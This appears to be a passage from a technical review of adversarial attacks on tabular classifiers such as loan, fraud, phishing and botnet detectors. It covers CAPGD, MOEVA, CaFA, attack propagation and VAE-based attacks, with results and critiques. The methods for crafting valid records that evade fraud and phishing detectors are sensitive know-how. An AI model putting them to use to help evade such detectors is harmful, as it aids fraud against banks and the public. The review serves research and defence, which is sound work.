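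Recomputing the dependent field satisfies an equality exactly. Setting total debt to 95,000 fixes the first contradiction but loses whatever the attack gained by lowering the total. Recomputing doesn't help with the accounts, because "no more than five" doesn't determine a value.

A constraint solver can hold some fields fixed and search for values of the others that satisfy both rules at once. If card debt and total debt are fixed, the mortgage has to be 87,000, whereas if card debt and the mortgage are fixed, the total has to be 95,000. Both results satisfy the rules, but a lender's model that penalises total debt might approve the first and refuse the second. An ordinary solver doesn't take the model's output into account, so the choice of which fields to hold fixed can determine whether the attack still works.

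The remaining option is evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidate records, combines and mutates them, and retains those that best balance fooling the model, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. It needs no gradients but requires many queries to the model.

### CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA

CAPGD combines penalties with recomputation. It improves on CPGD, an earlier attack from the same group, which runs PGD on the loss

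L′(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ),

where ℓ is the model's ordinary loss, h(x) the model's output, y the true label and the ωᵢ are the rules. CPGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule whether or not the search is going well, and it starts only from the original record. CAPGD works as follows:

1. Start once from the original record and once from a random point within the perturbation budget ε.
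2. Take a gradient step on L′, with an initial step size of 2ε, and project the result back into the budget.
3. Blend three quarters of that move with a quarter of the previous one, so that the search keeps some momentum, and project again.
4. For every violated rule of the form "field = formula", recompute the field.
5. At preset checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised L′, or if the best L′ has stalled since the last checkpoint at an unchanged step size.
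6. Return the record with the highest L′ found.

The repair in step 4 can push a record over the budget or break another rule. The projection in the next iteration brings the record back within the budget, and a final check accepts a record only if it fools the model, satisfies every rule and lies within ε of the original. The repair goes through the rules once, in the order listed. If a form contains both total debt and the ratio of that total to income, repairing the ratio first will calculate it from the unrepaired total.

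MOEVA, the evolutionary attack, ran for 100 generations in these tests, producing 100 new candidates in each and keeping 200. CAA runs CAPGD first, then applies MOEVA only to the records on which CAPGD failed.

Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on five neural-network designs and four datasets. URL contains features of web addresses, some of them phishing. LCLD contains loans from the American company Lending Club, WiDS contains records of intensive-care patients, and CTU contains network traffic, some of it from botnets. The researchers attacked only the class where an error matters most, such as phishing addresses or loans that the borrower failed to repay. The results below show the percentage of records that one of the five designs, TabNet, still classified correctly under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5.

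| Dataset | Relational rules | Before attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds (CAPGD / MOEVA / CAA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 14 | 93.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 8 / 165 / 58 |
| LCLD | 10 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 / 68 / 23 |
| WiDS | 30 | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 5 / 77 / 25 |
| CTU | 360 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 / 157 / 182 |

On WiDS, the fall from 79.7% to 5.3% means that CAA found a valid adversarial record for about 93% of the patients the model had classified correctly. The older CPGD lowered the figure only to 76.0% on WiDS and had no effect on LCLD.

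TabNet was unusually easy to fool. STG, a model that learns which features to ignore, kept 58.0% accuracy under attack on URL, 53.6% on LCLD and 63.8% on WiDS. On CTU, its accuracy stayed at 95.3%.

The two component attacks succeed on somewhat different records. Across all models and datasets, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where both MOEVA and a slower graph-search attack called BF\* failed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 where the other two failed. Running the faster CAPGD first saves time when it succeeds often. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA, but on CTU, where CAPGD almost never succeeded, it took 8% to 16% longer. MOEVA also works on models without gradients. On XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, it cut accuracy on LCLD from 68.3% to 9.1%.

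Removing the adaptive step size from CAPGD left TabNet's accuracy on WiDS at 42.3%, compared with 10.2% under the full attack. Removing the repair in step 4 left its accuracy on LCLD at 30.4%, compared with 6.3%, but hardly changed the results on the other three datasets. That makes sense because the repair acts only on equalities with a single field on one side. The URL rules, for example, are inequalities, such as a hostname being no longer than the full address, and if-then conditions.

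### Too many rules, and rules that conflict

The features in CTU come from FENCE, an earlier attack by Chernikova and Oprea (2019) for neural networks in constrained settings. Because CTU summarises packets, bytes and durations for each network port, it has 756 features and many rules between them. FENCE also builds feasibility into a gradient attack, by updating the features that depend on any feature it changes.

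CAPGD's failure on CTU is not evidence that the models are robust. Simonetto and colleagues split the dataset's 360 rules into groups and reran the attacks. A single equality between two sums, involving 90 features in all, was enough to stop CAPGD on all five models. CAPGD's repair operator can't act on such a rule because neither side is a single field. With only the 34 rules that cap the average packet size at 1,500 bytes, CAPGD reduced TabNet's accuracy to 31.4%.

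The number of rules also mattered. Another group contains 324 simple inequalities, such as a minimum that can't exceed a maximum. CAPGD reduced TabNet's accuracy to 43.0% with a random 10% of them in force, 59.9% with 25%, 84.5% with 50%, and 95.3% with all of them, which was almost the same as before the attack. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero under the complete set, so valid adversarial records existed that CAPGD's gradient search couldn't find.

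MOEVA can also stop too early. The RLN network's accuracy on CTU was still 94.0% after 100 generations, but it fell to 24.1% after 200 and 0% after 1,000. STG's accuracy stayed at 95.3% throughout, which is better evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

A longer search doesn't always help, though. Against another network on LCLD, CAA reduced accuracy to 7.9% when MOEVA ran for 100 generations, but only to 10.5% when it ran for 1,000. MOEVA optimizes several objectives at once, and when every candidate is best at some trade-off between them, it still has to discard some. Simonetto and colleagues argue that it was discarding valid adversarial records. With a population ten times larger, its success rate rose throughout the run, but the run took 3.4 times as long.

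Conflicting rules cause a different problem. A larger perturbation budget includes every record that a smaller one allows, so an ideal attack would do at least as well with it. But on LCLD, STG's accuracy under CAA rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when the budget went from 1 to 5. The likely reason, according to Simonetto and colleagues, is that the limits on single fields can conflict with the relations between fields. In the loan example, suppose the largest total debt in the training data was 100,000 euros. If an attack raises the mortgage to 100,000 and card debt to 10,000, both within their own limits, the total must be 110,000, which exceeds its limit. If the total is clipped to 100,000, it no longer equals the sum of the debts. A small budget doesn't let the attack change values enough to cause this conflict.

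### Mining the rules from data

Simonetto and colleagues wrote their rules by hand from knowledge of each dataset. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules automatically from the training data, runs the attack without enforcing them, and then projects the result onto the set of inputs that satisfy them.

The rules are denial constraints, which database researchers use to detect errors. Each one lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. On the loan form, for example, an application with at least as much mortgage debt and at least as much card debt as another cannot have a smaller total. Comparing every candidate with every training record would be slow, so the program pairs each rule with a chosen training record, which turns the comparisons into fixed thresholds. If that record has a mortgage of 90,000, card debt of 4,000 and a total of 94,000, the rule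 forbids a total below 94,000 for any candidate with a mortgage of at least 90,000 and card debt of at least 4,000.

This catches the contradictory application, whose total was 92,000. It would miss a total of 94,500, even though the debts add up to 95,000. Thresholds from other training records narrow the gap, but a finite set of them only approximates a sum.

The TabPGD attack scales its steps to each field's range and limits the change to any numeric field to 1/30 of that range. It rounds integer fields as it runs and picks categories by the gradient accumulated over all steps so far. An optional extension, CWL0, reruns the attack up to 30 times. After each run, CWL0 scores every field by how much its change contributes to the loss and freezes the lowest-scoring field at its original value.

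Finally, CaFA uses Z3, an automated solver, to repair any record that breaks a mined rule. It first lets Z3 change the fields that the rules constrain least, since those are easiest to reassign, and uses a binary search to release as few fields as possible, up to half of them. This helps preserve the attack because the other fields keep their adversarial values.

The next table covers a phishing dataset, a bank marketing dataset, and Adult, which records people's jobs and incomes. All results are for a plain neural network. "Both" is the percentage of test records that were misclassified and satisfied the mined rules, which is the closest figure here to a valid success rate.

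| Dataset | TabPGD, misclassified | TabPGD, both | After solver, misclassified | After solver, both | MOEVA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 99.8 | 19.3 | 78.5 | 67.0 | 43.5 |
| Bank | 77.1 | 9.9 | 54.5 | 28.4 | 8.8 |
| Adult | 86.6 | 16.3 | 72.6 | 32.5 | 20.5 |

The solver lowered the misclassification rate by 14 to 23 percentage points but at least doubled the share of records that met both conditions. On the bank data, only 57% of records satisfied the rules afterwards, presumably because the solver often found no solution within the fields and distances it could use.

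CWL0 barely changed the final figures for the bank and Adult data and lowered the one for phishing to 58.5%, but it reduced the number of changed fields, for example from 5.5 to 3.1 out of 10 on phishing. It also helps when the attacker has no mined rules. On phishing, the share of records meeting both conditions before any repair rose from 19.3% to 47.4%, because a record with fewer changes is less likely to contain a contradiction. CaFA ran about as fast as plain PGD, and the solver was its main bottleneck.

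How informative these numbers are depends on the rules, which Ben-Tov and colleagues judge by completeness and soundness. Completeness is the share of genuine test records that satisfy every rule. Soundness is the share of compliant records that the rules reject after a relation known to hold is deliberately broken. On the bank data, 5,000 rules had a completeness of 88.3% and a soundness of 75.1%. About 3.5 million thresholds rejected every altered record but also 85.6% of genuine ones. A set of 100 rules accepted 99.1% of genuine records and rejected 7.1% of altered ones.

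Attack success depends on which rules define a valid record. On the same data and against the same classifier, CaFA's success rate was about 78% under a lenient set of rules and about 30% under one that balanced the two properties well. A success rate for "valid" records therefore means little unless the rules are reported with it.

In earlier work, Sheatsley and colleagues used a different mining algorithm and concluded that such constraints make models considerably harder to attack, with at most 60.0% success on the phishing data. CaFA reached 87.6% under rules of that type, so a good part of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks. But those rules caught only 7.9% of the planted errors on the bank data. If they miss as many errors on the phishing data, some of CaFA's successful attacks could not exist as real pages.

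Even the relations used as the standard for soundness partly reflect patterns in the data rather than strict limits on valid inputs. One requires students to be single and at most 35 years old, which holds for 99.8% of the bank's customers. But a married 40-year-old student can still fill in the form, so counting such a record as infeasible makes the model look safer than it is.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to build real pages from the adversarial vectors for 11 phishing sites. With the best variants, about 55% of the pages could be built and evaded the detector. Adding the mined rules to CWL0 brought no improvement, because the miner had missed finer relations, such as those between different proportions of links on a page. Eleven sites are too few to rank the variants, but trying to build real pages tests the mined rules in a way that doesn't depend on the rules themselves.

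### Side effects, and when a real attack exists

Even a perfect set of rules describes only which vectors are consistent, and editing a real object to reach one can bring side-effect features with it. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ\* + η,

where x is the original vector, δ\* the perturbation the attacker wanted, T the edits to the real object z, and η the side effects.

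Suppose an attack on the loan model requires total debt to fall by 4,000 euros and everything else to stay the same. If the applicant uses savings to pay off their cards, card debt and savings each fall by 4,000 too, and the number of open accounts drops if they close the cards. These three changes make up η. Lower card debt may help the application, and lower savings may hurt it. Another applicant who owes 10,000 on cards could make the same payment and keep the accounts open, so η depends on the object as well as the edit. Pierazzi and colleagues note that calculating η in advance is generally infeasible for software.

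"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" compares adding side-effect features, written η, to projection. The feature-space attack leads to a point outside the region of real objects, and η is the displacement needed to bring that point back. If the attack stopped just past the decision boundary, this displacement can strengthen the attack or undo it.

The same notation gives the exact form of their two existence results. Let Ω be the constraints on vectors and Γ the full constraints on real objects, which imply Ω. Let fₜ be a score that is negative when the model assigns the class the attacker wants. The necessary condition for a real attack is that

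some δ satisfying Ω gives fₜ(x + δ) < 0.

The sufficient condition keeps this and adds that

for every δ satisfying Ω, some edit T satisfying Γ gives φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

The addition asks for more than an attacker needs, since a single reachable harmful vector would do.

The necessary condition holds only because Ω follows from the real constraints. If a rule is false, like the one about students, a real attack may exist outside Ω, so even a proof that Ω contains no harmful vector would not rule out an attack. A missing rule undermines the sufficient condition. If nothing in Ω ties total debt to its parts, some permitted δ lowers the total alone, and no edit to the application can produce that change. False rules therefore matter most to someone trying to certify a model, and missing rules to someone claiming to have broken it.

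Pierazzi and colleagues add the corollary that an attacker who can set some features exactly and without side effects can search only those features, and any harmful vector found there corresponds to a real object. In the loan example, the requested term might qualify, but card debt wouldn't because changing it also changes the total.

### When one change alters several rows

Derived features can also depend on other records. Fraud detectors rely heavily on these features, such as how much was charged to a card in the past hour and how the latest charge compares with the card's average.

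For example, a card has payments of 30, 60, 90, 300, 60, 30 and 60 euros, and a model receives each payment along with the average of that payment and the two before it. The fourth payment is fraudulent, and the fraudster reduces it from 300 to 120 euros.

| Payment | Amount | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 300, reduced to 120 | 150 | 90 |
| 5 | 60 | 150 | 90 |
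| 6 | 30 | 130 | 70 |
| 7 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

If each average covers a window of three payments, reducing one payment by 180 euros lowers three averages by 60 euros each. In general, changing one payment by d shifts k averages by d/k each, where k is the number of payments in the window.

An attack on the derived features could easily, for example, change the average at payment 4 to 90 and leave the other averages unchanged. With the first three payments fixed, an average of 90 requires payment 4 to be 120 euros. Keeping the next average at 150 then requires payment 5 to be 240 instead of 60. The average at payment 6 is still 130, but the one at payment 7 rises from 50 to 110, so the discrepancy has only moved to a later payment. Payment 5 may also belong to the genuine cardholder, in which case the fraudster can't change it.

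An approximate inverse starts from the desired feature values and searches for raw records whose features come close to them. In forward propagation, the attacker changes only raw fields, the system's own formulas recompute every derived feature, and the model scores the result. The derived features therefore always match the raw fields, and the attacker does not need to map anything back. However, every candidate requires a recomputation, and the attacker can no longer follow gradients directly to the raw fields if the formulas involve counts, categories or time windows.

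### Feedzai's attack propagation

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to card fraud in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. They explain the choice of direction using a count of a card's transactions over the past 24 hours. If an attack raises the count directly from 5 to 12, someone has to find several other transactions and shift their times into the window, and each shift changes other counts and sums.

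Their method changes a fraudulent transaction in four stages. It first alters fields such as the network connection or location. Then it shifts the time and updates the aggregated features. Next it changes the amount and updates those features again. Finally, if the attack uses a different card, it resets the features that belong to the old one. Fields that depend on each other change together; for example, a new card gets all its attributes from one real card in the data.

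Some computed features can be updated exactly. If a card's spending over the past hour is 1,200 euros, including the current transaction of 100, then reducing that transaction to 50 makes the sum 1,150. Ratios and other formulas that use a single row are just as simple to update.

Shifting the time is harder, because different transactions then fall inside the window. Recomputing every aggregate for every candidate would be expensive, so Melo and colleagues estimate these in two ways:

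- For large groups, such as all of a shop's sales in a month, one transaction more or less hardly matters. The program looks up the average value of the feature around the new time.
- For small groups, such as one card's recent payments, a regression model predicts the new values from the original transaction and the length of the shift. Its training examples are transactions that the researchers moved by between a minute and a week, with the aggregates recomputed exactly.

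Melo and colleagues measure distance in the raw fields by the effort each change takes a fraudster. After interviewing fraud experts, they assigned 3 points for changing the network connection, 4 for the location, up to 18 for the time, up to 26 for the amount, 33 for a new card number and 49 for an entirely different card. The maximum changes add up to 100 points. The amount can range from 2% of the original to five times as much, and its points depend on the logarithm of the ratio. They call the values illustrative, and a new card might well take less effort for a thief with a long list of stolen ones.

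Of about 180 million transactions from a payment network, the study used the 34 million made without a physical card, 1.2% of which were fraudulent. Training used ten weeks of data, validation four and testing six. The model was a set of decision trees with about 250 engineered features. Before any attack, it caught 58% of frauds while raising false alarms on 1% of legitimate transactions.

The regression models predicted some aggregates poorly, so the researchers removed those features. This did not significantly reduce the classifier's accuracy, but the model they attacked differed slightly from the original.

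Random search was a strong attack. With 500 random combinations of changes per transaction, it succeeded on about 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the budget, and the rate jumped once the budget allowed a new card. A greedy search, which tries every field at each step and keeps the best change, did better at nearly every budget. Two methods that need less computation and work through the fields in random order mostly did worse than random search. Including time shifts made random search take four times as long, which shows that forward propagation can be slow even with estimated aggregates.

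Melo and colleagues then trained the model against these attacks. They repeatedly attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, added the altered transactions to the data and continued training. Under moderate attacks, this prevented a drop in performance of about 30%. Under the strongest attacks, the original model did no better than guessing, while the retrained models performed much better. On unaltered test data, the retrained models lost between 4% and 7% of their performance. Training with a larger budget didn't always improve robustness. Models trained with budgets of 65 and 82 were similarly robust, since both budgets allow the same types of change, and a model trained with a budget of 30 was more robust to small attacks than either.

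These results are about the most realistic available for derived features, because the attacker changes only fields that a fraudster controls. But when an attack shifts the time of a transaction, its success is judged from estimated aggregates, and an error in the estimate can put the transaction on the wrong side of the decision threshold. The attacks also update features only for the transaction under attack. In the example with seven payments, they would update payment 4 but miss the changes at payments 5 and 6, either of which might raise or suppress another alarm. Counting valid successes would require replaying each altered transaction and the later ones on the same card through the full system.

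## Learned decoders and embedding-guided search

Repairs based on formulas, solvers or recomputation need someone to state the table's rules. A neural network can instead learn from examples how fields tend to vary together. An attacker can search the network's embedding space and decode the result into a record, or search over the fields and use the embedding only as a guide. But learned patterns are weaker than rules, so a decoded record can resemble the data and still have fields that contradict each other.

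### Attacking through a variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a record into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the record from that code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate. During training, the decoder receives a code drawn at random from the distribution they define, so it has to learn to turn nearby codes into similar records.

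*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* builds an attack on a VAE whose training loss has four parts:

loss = numeric error + category error + β · KL + α · classification error

The numeric error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt numbers. The category error grows as the decoder gives less probability to the true category. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far each code's distribution is from a standard normal. A small extra network predicts the label from the code, and its classification error pushes the encoder to place the classes in separate regions.

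After training, the attack on a single record works as follows:

1. The encoder looks up a learned vector for each category, processes the numeric fields in ordinary network layers, and combines everything into a mean code z of 8 or 16 numbers.
2. The attack starts with a perturbation δ of zero.
3. The decoder turns z + δ into a record, with one output for each numeric field and a set of probabilities for each categorical field.
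4. The target classifier scores the decoded record, and a gradient step adjusts δ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to 300 times. The decoder then produces the final record, using argmax to pick each category.

The loss in step 4 adapts the Carlini and Wagner attack:

λ · max(Z_y − max Zᵢ, 0) + ‖δ‖²

Z_y is the classifier's score for the true class, and the inner maximum runs over all other classes. Their difference is the margin, which must fall to zero before the prediction changes. This attack fixes λ at 1, whereas Carlini and Wagner's method searches for a suitable constant.

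A fixed λ can stop the search too early. Suppose the margin starts at 2 and falls by 1.5 for each unit the code moves. With λ = 1, the search minimizes (2 − 1.5d) + d², where d is the length of the move. The minimum is at d = 0.75, where the margin is still 0.875, so the attack fails, although a move of 1.33 would have succeeded. With λ = 2, the search would go that far. In a sensitivity test on the Adult data, the success rate was 52% with λ = 0.5 and 67% with λ = 1, the largest value the researchers tried. The published success rates therefore depend on λ and probably understate what a latent search can find.

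As with relaxed sampling, a mixture of categories that fools the classifier during the search may stop working after the argmax in step 5. The paper doesn't explain how the attack handles this.

The decoder also cannot enforce a relational constraint. Given the code of an applicant with a mortgage of 90,000 euros, card debt of 4,000 and a total of 94,000, it might return 88,700, 4,600 and 93,900. Each figure is close to the original, but the parts add up to 93,300, not 93,900. Nor can the decoder keep immutable features fixed, because every latent coordinate can influence every field. The researchers deliberately left immutability and feasibility out of their experiments.

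### Success and outliers on six datasets

The experiments covered three classifiers: a plain neural network (MLP); a soft decision tree, which sends each record down several branches with different probabilities; and TabTransformer, which uses attention to relate fields to each other. The six datasets included German credit, for predicting loan defaults; Electricity, for predicting price changes; Pendigits, for identifying handwritten digits from pen movements; and Covertype, for identifying types of forest. The researchers attacked 152 records from German credit and about 500 from each of the other datasets.

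The next table gives results for the MLP. Each pair of figures shows the attack success rate followed by the outlier rate, which is the share of altered records whose latent codes lie unusually far from the training data. The second column shows how often the decoder reproduced the right category from an unperturbed code.

| Dataset | Categories rebuilt correctly | FGSM | PGD in latent space | VAE attack |
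|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 98.6 | 95.8 / 78.2 | 59.2 / 79.4 | 51.0 / 16.5 |
| Phishing | 95.5 | 94.6 / 100 | 93.0 / 77.4 | 98.0 / 17.8 |
| German credit | 73.9 | 98.7 / 78.0 | 18.1 / 7.4 | 9.4 / 0 |
| Electricity | 99.9 | 59.6 / 0 | 73.2 / 9.3 | 80.2 / 3.0 |
| Pendigits | no categories | 77.0 / 0 | 66.0 / 6.4 | 90.8 / 5.5 |
| Covertype | 99.99 | 92.4 / 100 | 85.1 / 46.3 | 88.7 / 36.1 |

On Adult, the VAE attack succeeded slightly more than half as often as FGSM but produced far fewer outliers. On Phishing and Covertype, it achieved a similar reduction in outliers with little or no drop in success rate. On Electricity and Pendigits, FGSM produced no outliers, and the benefit of the VAE attack was a higher success rate.

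Results also varied with the classifier. On Adult, the VAE attack succeeded on 49.4% of records against the soft decision tree and 29.0% against TabTransformer. On Pendigits, the rates were 53.8% against the soft decision tree and 97.4% against TabTransformer.

Searching in the latent space can't by itself explain the VAE attack's lower outlier rates. Latent-space PGD still had an outlier rate of 79.4% on Adult, slightly above FGSM's. It can move each coordinate by up to 0.5, so a code with 16 coordinates can travel up to 2 units (0.5 × √16). The VAE attack penalises distance, and its average move was 0.85 in the sensitivity test with λ = 1. Much of its advantage may therefore come from looking for a small change. Isolating the effect of the latent space would require an attack on the original fields that also minimises the change, but the two input-space baselines, FGSM and PGD, both use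 up a fixed perturbation budget.

DeltaZ, another attack borrowed from work on images, multiplies each latent coordinate by an adjustable factor and can flip its sign. It fooled the MLP on 73.4% of Adult records with an outlier rate of 31.9%, but fooled TabTransformer on only 3.8%. It works only when there are two classes.

The success rate on German credit was only 9.4%, which the researchers attribute to a lack of data for training the VAE, since the dataset has 1,000 records. FGSM fooled the same classifier on 98.7% of records, so the low rate reflects the decoder's weakness and is a poor measure of the classifier's robustness.

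### What decoding changes by itself

A decoder alters records even when δ is zero. German credit has 11 categorical fields, and at 73.9% accuracy the decoder gets an average of 2.9 wrong per record. It averages 1.3 errors per record on Phishing, which has 29 such fields, and about one error per nine records on Adult, which has 8.

Numeric values change too, with an average squared error on German credit of 0.216 in standardised units, or a typical error of about 0.47 standard deviations. If incomes on the invented loan form have a standard deviation of 30,000 euros, an error of that size is about 14,000 euros. The attack's reported perturbation doesn't include these changes, because ‖δ‖ measures only how far the code moved.

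These errors can also change the prediction. When the classifier already misclassifies the decoded record at δ = 0, the attack loss is zero, so the search stops immediately and the record counts as a success without any perturbation. Suppose an attack succeeds on 255 of 500 records, or 51%, and decoding alone accounts for 40 of them. The perturbation then caused misclassification on 215 of the other 460 records, or 46.7%.

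The necessary control is to decode each record's unperturbed embedding and run the result through the same classifier. This shows how many fields and predictions change from reconstruction alone. An attacker could reduce these changes by restoring the original value of each field where the perturbed and unperturbed reconstructions agree. The edited record would need to be checked again, since restoring a field might undo the attack.

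In a different test of reconstruction, the researchers trained new classifiers on decoded records and compared their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on the originals. Training on decoded records lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on Adult, 1.0 on German credit and 4.2 on Covertype, which shows that the decoded data still contain much of the information needed to predict the labels. But a new classifier can adapt to the decoder's mistakes, whereas the classifier under attack learned from genuine records.

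Their comparison with a generative adversarial network (GAN) shows that retrained accuracy can be misleading. A GAN trains a generator to produce records that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. On Phishing, classifiers trained on the GAN's reconstructions lost only 0.04 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 1.84 for the VAE. Yet the GAN's reconstructions captured 45% of the variance in the numeric fields, while the VAE's captured 83%. On Adult, the GAN reproduced 11.6% of categories correctly and the VAE 98.6%.

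These figures support using a VAE when an attack needs faithful reconstructions. They don't show that GAN-based attacks fail, because the researchers didn't run any. A standard GAN has no encoder to map an existing record to a latent code, and the researchers left GANs with encoders to future work.

### Attempts to change fewer fields

On Adult, the VAE attack against the MLP changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 fields. An attacker who has to make each change in the real world would prefer fewer, so the researchers tried three ways to reduce the number.

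Counting changed fields gives no useful gradient, so one method replaced the count with a smooth function, the sum of σ(20 · |change| − 0.1) over all fields, where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With weights on this penalty from 0.01 to 1, the average number of changed fields stayed between 4.65 and 4.88. The function's shape helps explain why the weight had little effect. A change of 0.1 contributes 0.87 to the sum, and a change of 0.5 contributes practically 1. Beyond that the curve is flat, so the penalty provides no useful gradient for restoring a field that has already moved far.

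Another method penalised the total size of the changes. At its strongest setting, the penalty cut this total from 4.45 to 2.55, but the attack's success rate fell from 51.0% to 29.0%. The penalty made each change smaller but removed few of them, so the attack still changed 4.55 fields per record.

Finally, a greedy search tried to undo the changes in each finished adversarial record one at a time while preserving the misclassification. It reduced the number of changed fields for only one combination of dataset and classifier, Phishing with the MLP.

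The researchers attribute the failures partly to the latent space, where one coordinate affects several fields at once. Reconstruction error may also contribute. Adult has four numeric fields, and a network that outputs a decimal number will almost never reproduce the original value exactly. If the count has no tolerance for tiny differences, all four fields count as changed in nearly every record, leaving only about 0.66 categorical changes for a penalty to remove. The greedy search is evidence against this explanation, since it should have been able to restore fields with trivial errors. Counting the changed fields in unperturbed reconstructions would help show whether reconstruction error contributes.

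### The in-distribution success rate

To combine effectiveness and plausibility in one figure, the researchers define the in-distribution success rate as

attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

On Adult with the MLP, this gives 0.510 × (1 − 0.165), or 42.6%. The result is meant to be the share of records that both fool the classifier and stay within the data distribution. But multiplying the two rates gives that share only if fooling the classifier and being an outlier are independent.

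Without independence, the same rates are consistent with a range of true shares. If every outlier on Adult was also a successful attack, the share of records that are successful and not outliers is 51.0 − 16.5 = 34.5%. If every outlier was a failed attack, it is 51.0%. For DeltaZ, the reported figure is 50.0% and the possible range is 41.5% to 68.1%. Because the two ranges overlap, these rates don't establish which attack did better. Successful attacks may well need larger moves, which would make them outliers more often than failed ones. The product would then overstate the true share. Counting the records that meet both conditions would avoid the problem and needs no extra experiments.

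The outlier test also depends on the space in which it measures outliers. It uses the latent space of the same VAE that generates the attack, and the attack minimises distance in that space. The formula as printed also evaluates the code z + δ before decoding, so the test won't detect an odd record that the decoder produces from an ordinary-looking code.

The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average code after adjusting for the spread and correlation of the coordinates. This distance can be small even for a code that lies in a gap between groups. Suppose one class has codes clustered around −2 and the other around +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall average is 0, so a code of 0 has a distance of zero even though almost no real record has a code near it. The VAE's classification loss is designed to separate the classes, and an adversarial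 code often has to move from one class towards the other, so it could easily end up in such a gap.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* also appears to have an error in its outlier cutoff. The printed test compares the unsquared Mahalanobis distance with 26.3, but that cutoff applies to the squared distance. If codes follow a normal distribution in k dimensions, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. For 16 dimensions, 95% of ordinary records have a squared distance below 26.3, so the cutoff for the distance itself should be √26.3, or 5.13. Used as printed, the test would miss most outliers.

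The results don't show which cutoff the experiments used. A correct test should flag about 5% of ordinary records, or 25 in 500, but the outlier rate for FGSM on Electricity was zero with all three classifiers. Either the looser cutoff or latent codes with fewer extreme values than a normal distribution could explain this. Only a check of the code could show whether the mistake affected the outlier rates or just the printed formula.

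### Searching over fields with an embedding as a guide

The attack in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) changes the record's own fields and uses an embedding only to help choose the changes. Because it never decodes an embedding back into a record, there is no reconstruction error, and fields that the attack doesn't select keep their exact original values.

The method needs a surrogate model made of two networks. An embedding network f turns the record into a short vector, and a small classifier predicts the label from that vector. The attack then repeats these steps until the surrogate's prediction changes or no changeable fields are left:

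1. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss for every field, and select the changeable field with the largest one that it hasn't selected before.
2. Adjust all the fields selected so far to fool the surrogate while keeping f(x\*), the embedding of the altered record, close to f(x).
3. Project each field onto its permitted values, for example by clipping a number or choosing a valid category.

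The selection excludes immutable features, which made up 22 of 52 fields in a Home Credit loan dataset, 81 of 126 in intensive-care records, and 48 of 157 in Airbnb listings. The Airbnb model predicts the logarithm of a price, and an attack on it succeeds if the prediction is off by more than 0.75. If the logarithm is natural, the predicted price is then off by a factor of more than 2.1.

In tests on 500 records from each dataset, the attack fooled the surrogate on 98.2% of records for Home Credit, 94.4% for intensive care and 99.8% for Airbnb. Successful attacks changed an average of 2.27, 3.51 and 5.28 fields respectively, and most changed only one or two. The attack was allowed to change every changeable field, but the averages stayed low because it added fields one at a time and stopped at the first success.

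Mathov and colleagues also tested how well the adversarial records transfer to three tree-based models, which are more common for this kind of data. The ranges below cover a decision tree, a random forest and the gradient-boosting system LightGBM.

| Dataset | Success on surrogate | Transfer to tree models | Transfer after adjusting the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit | 98.2% | 36–38% | 42–48% |
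| Intensive care | 94.4% | 20–27% | 36–61% |
| Airbnb | 99.8% | 14–21% | 30–33% |

The adjusted attack selects fields by their importance in the target model instead of by the surrogate's gradients. This requires some knowledge of the target, so the last column doesn't apply to an attacker who has only a surrogate. Even with that knowledge, more than half of the adversarial records failed to transfer in most cases. Mathov and colleagues conclude that models trained on tables are as vulnerable as those trained on images. The surrogate results support this for neural networks, but the evidence for tree models is much weaker.

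The projection in step 3 does not guarantee validity as they define it. They call a record consistent if its whole combination of values is sufficiently probable for its class, but the projection checks only that each value is possible for its own field. Their example of an inconsistent record, one with a year of birth later than the year of death, would pass the projection if both years were permitted values.

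The embedding is supposed to discourage such combinations, but its training does little to ensure this. Mathov and colleagues train it with a triplet loss, which pulls records with the same label together and pushes records with different labels apart. Nearby vectors therefore indicate that two records have similar outcomes, but not that both records could exist. For Home Credit, the embedding also compresses 52 fields into four numbers, so very different combinations of fields can land close together. The researchers leave it to future work to test properly whether the attack preserves correlations between fields.

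The search is also weakened by its use of integer codes for unordered categories. Mathov and colleagues point out that a gradient has no clear meaning for such fields, yet their attack follows gradients through the codes, and most of the fields it changed were categorical.

### Generators with a constraint layer

A trained generator can turn a record into an adversarial one in a single pass, without a search for each record. The blog post *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data Using Generative Models* presents this speed as the main advantage. But generators learn patterns in the data rather than the rules behind them, so their output needs a repair step that guarantees validity.

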